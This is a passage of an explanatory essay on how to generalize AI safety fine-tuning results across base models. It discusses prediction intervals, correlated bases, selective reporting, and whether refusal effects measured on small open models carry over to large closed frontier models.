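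Kumar and colleagues also trained Yi for four passes through the data per stage instead of five, because five made its answers slightly worse. Adjusting the settings for each base model is sensible engineering, but it changes what the experiment measures from how one fixed procedure performs on different bases to how well the method performs when researchers adjust it for each one. The control should then get as much adjustment as the method.

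In the SafeTune figures, two similar averages differ in how well they predict the effect on a new model. Fine-tuning on general instructions reduced refusals by 35 points on average, with a prediction interval from −64 to −7, so a developer with a new model can expect some reduction. Fine-tuning on code reduced refusals by 29 points on average, but its prediction interval is wider than the whole range of possible changes, so the developer has to measure the effect on the new model.

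### Related bases and missing bases

Pooling brings back the problem of redundancy, because the bases may themselves be related. Suppose the effects on any two of B bases have a correlation of r, perhaps because the bases learned from much of the same text. The average is then less precise than it would be with unrelated bases. The effects also resemble each other more, so the observed spread is too small. Together these make the true standard error

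√[(1 + (B − 1)r) / (1 − r)]

times as large as the one calculated for independent bases. For three bases with r = 0.5 the factor is 2. The interval for the average effect on A, B and C widens from −5.5 to −0.5 to about −8 to 2, and the prediction interval for an unrelated base widens to about −11 to 5.

Three bases are too few to estimate r, so the researcher has to try a few values or choose bases with as little in common as possible. If only some of the bases are close relatives, like the two Llamas in the SafeTune table, the researcher can average their effects first and count them as one base. Chang and colleagues' 25 recipes also overlap. Three mix the same two text collections in different proportions, and several others are one collection with different parts removed. Chang and colleagues compute their intervals as if the recipes were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably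 greater.

Selective reporting can do more damage than relatedness. An intervention's effect might average zero but vary between bases with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a research group tries it on six bases and publishes only the three best results, those three will show a reduction of 2.8 points on average, and they'll all tend to point the same way. Readers would see what looks like a successful replication on three bases. This can happen without dishonesty, because a failed run on an unfamiliar base can look like a software problem.

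A similar selection can occur across a whole field even if nobody hides a result. If most researchers test new training methods on Qwen because it responds well, the published effects describe Qwen. The random-reward experiments suggest that some of those gains would have appeared with almost any reward. Listing the base models before training begins and reporting a result for every one guards against hidden results. To guard against the field's selection, the list must also include base models that researchers rarely use. Chang and colleagues fixed many of their predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed, which makes their results easier to trust.

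### From small open models to closed frontier models

The models that matter most for safety are often *frontier models*, the most capable ones available, and many of their developers don't release the weights. Most of the models in these experiments have 11 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor's Composer 2 is built on, has about a trillion.

A result carries over to a frontier model if the effect depends only on characteristics the researcher has measured, and if the tested models cover the frontier model's values for those characteristics. Size already fails the second condition, because the frontier model is larger than the tested ones. Kumar and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3, with one seed each, and found that the benefit of their method grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. At that rate of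 about 12 points per doubling, the benefit would exceed 100 points at a trillion parameters, seven doublings later, which is impossible. The trend has to flatten somewhere, but three models are too few to show where. On requests designed to get around refusals, the benefit was already no larger at 8 billion than at 4 billion.

Even among small models, size doesn't reliably predict how an intervention will affect a model. In the SafeTune table, training on code harmed the smallest model most but barely affected the next smallest. Chang and colleagues compared their models with OLMo 2 1B, a released model with similar training data and post-training. Across the harmful requests, their models' refusals had a correlation with OLMo's of 0.32 at 150 million parameters, 0.44 at 300 million and 0.67 at one billion. The smallest models were therefore a poor guide to which requests OLMo would refuse.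 At all three sizes, though, a new pretraining run changed the pattern of refusals much more than a new post-training seed did.

Frontier models also already refuse most dangerous requests before any new training is added. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment on the original releases of the three models, with the built-in safety training intact, harmful responses were already rare, so their method had few left to remove. A large effect on a model without safeguards may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same training would add to a frontier model.

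Small open models are still useful for disproving general claims. If a developer says that fine-tuning on code never weakens refusals, one Llama model whose refusals weaken after such fine-tuning refutes the claim. Tests on small models can also show when an intervention's effect varies so much between base models that nobody should assume the intervention will work on the next one.

The developer of a closed model can run the crossed experiment on its own checkpoints from just before safety training. This costs far less than pretraining, though a full post-training run at that scale is still expensive. A shorter run on an earlier checkpoint would be cheaper, but the final one might respond differently, given the results from the two OLMo checkpoints.

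Outside researchers have fewer options than developers. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, a researcher can apply the intervention to one copy of the finished model and ordinary training to another. Comparing the two copies estimates what the intervention adds to the model's existing safety training. To estimate the effect of that existing training, the researcher would need a checkpoint from before it, which only the developer can provide.
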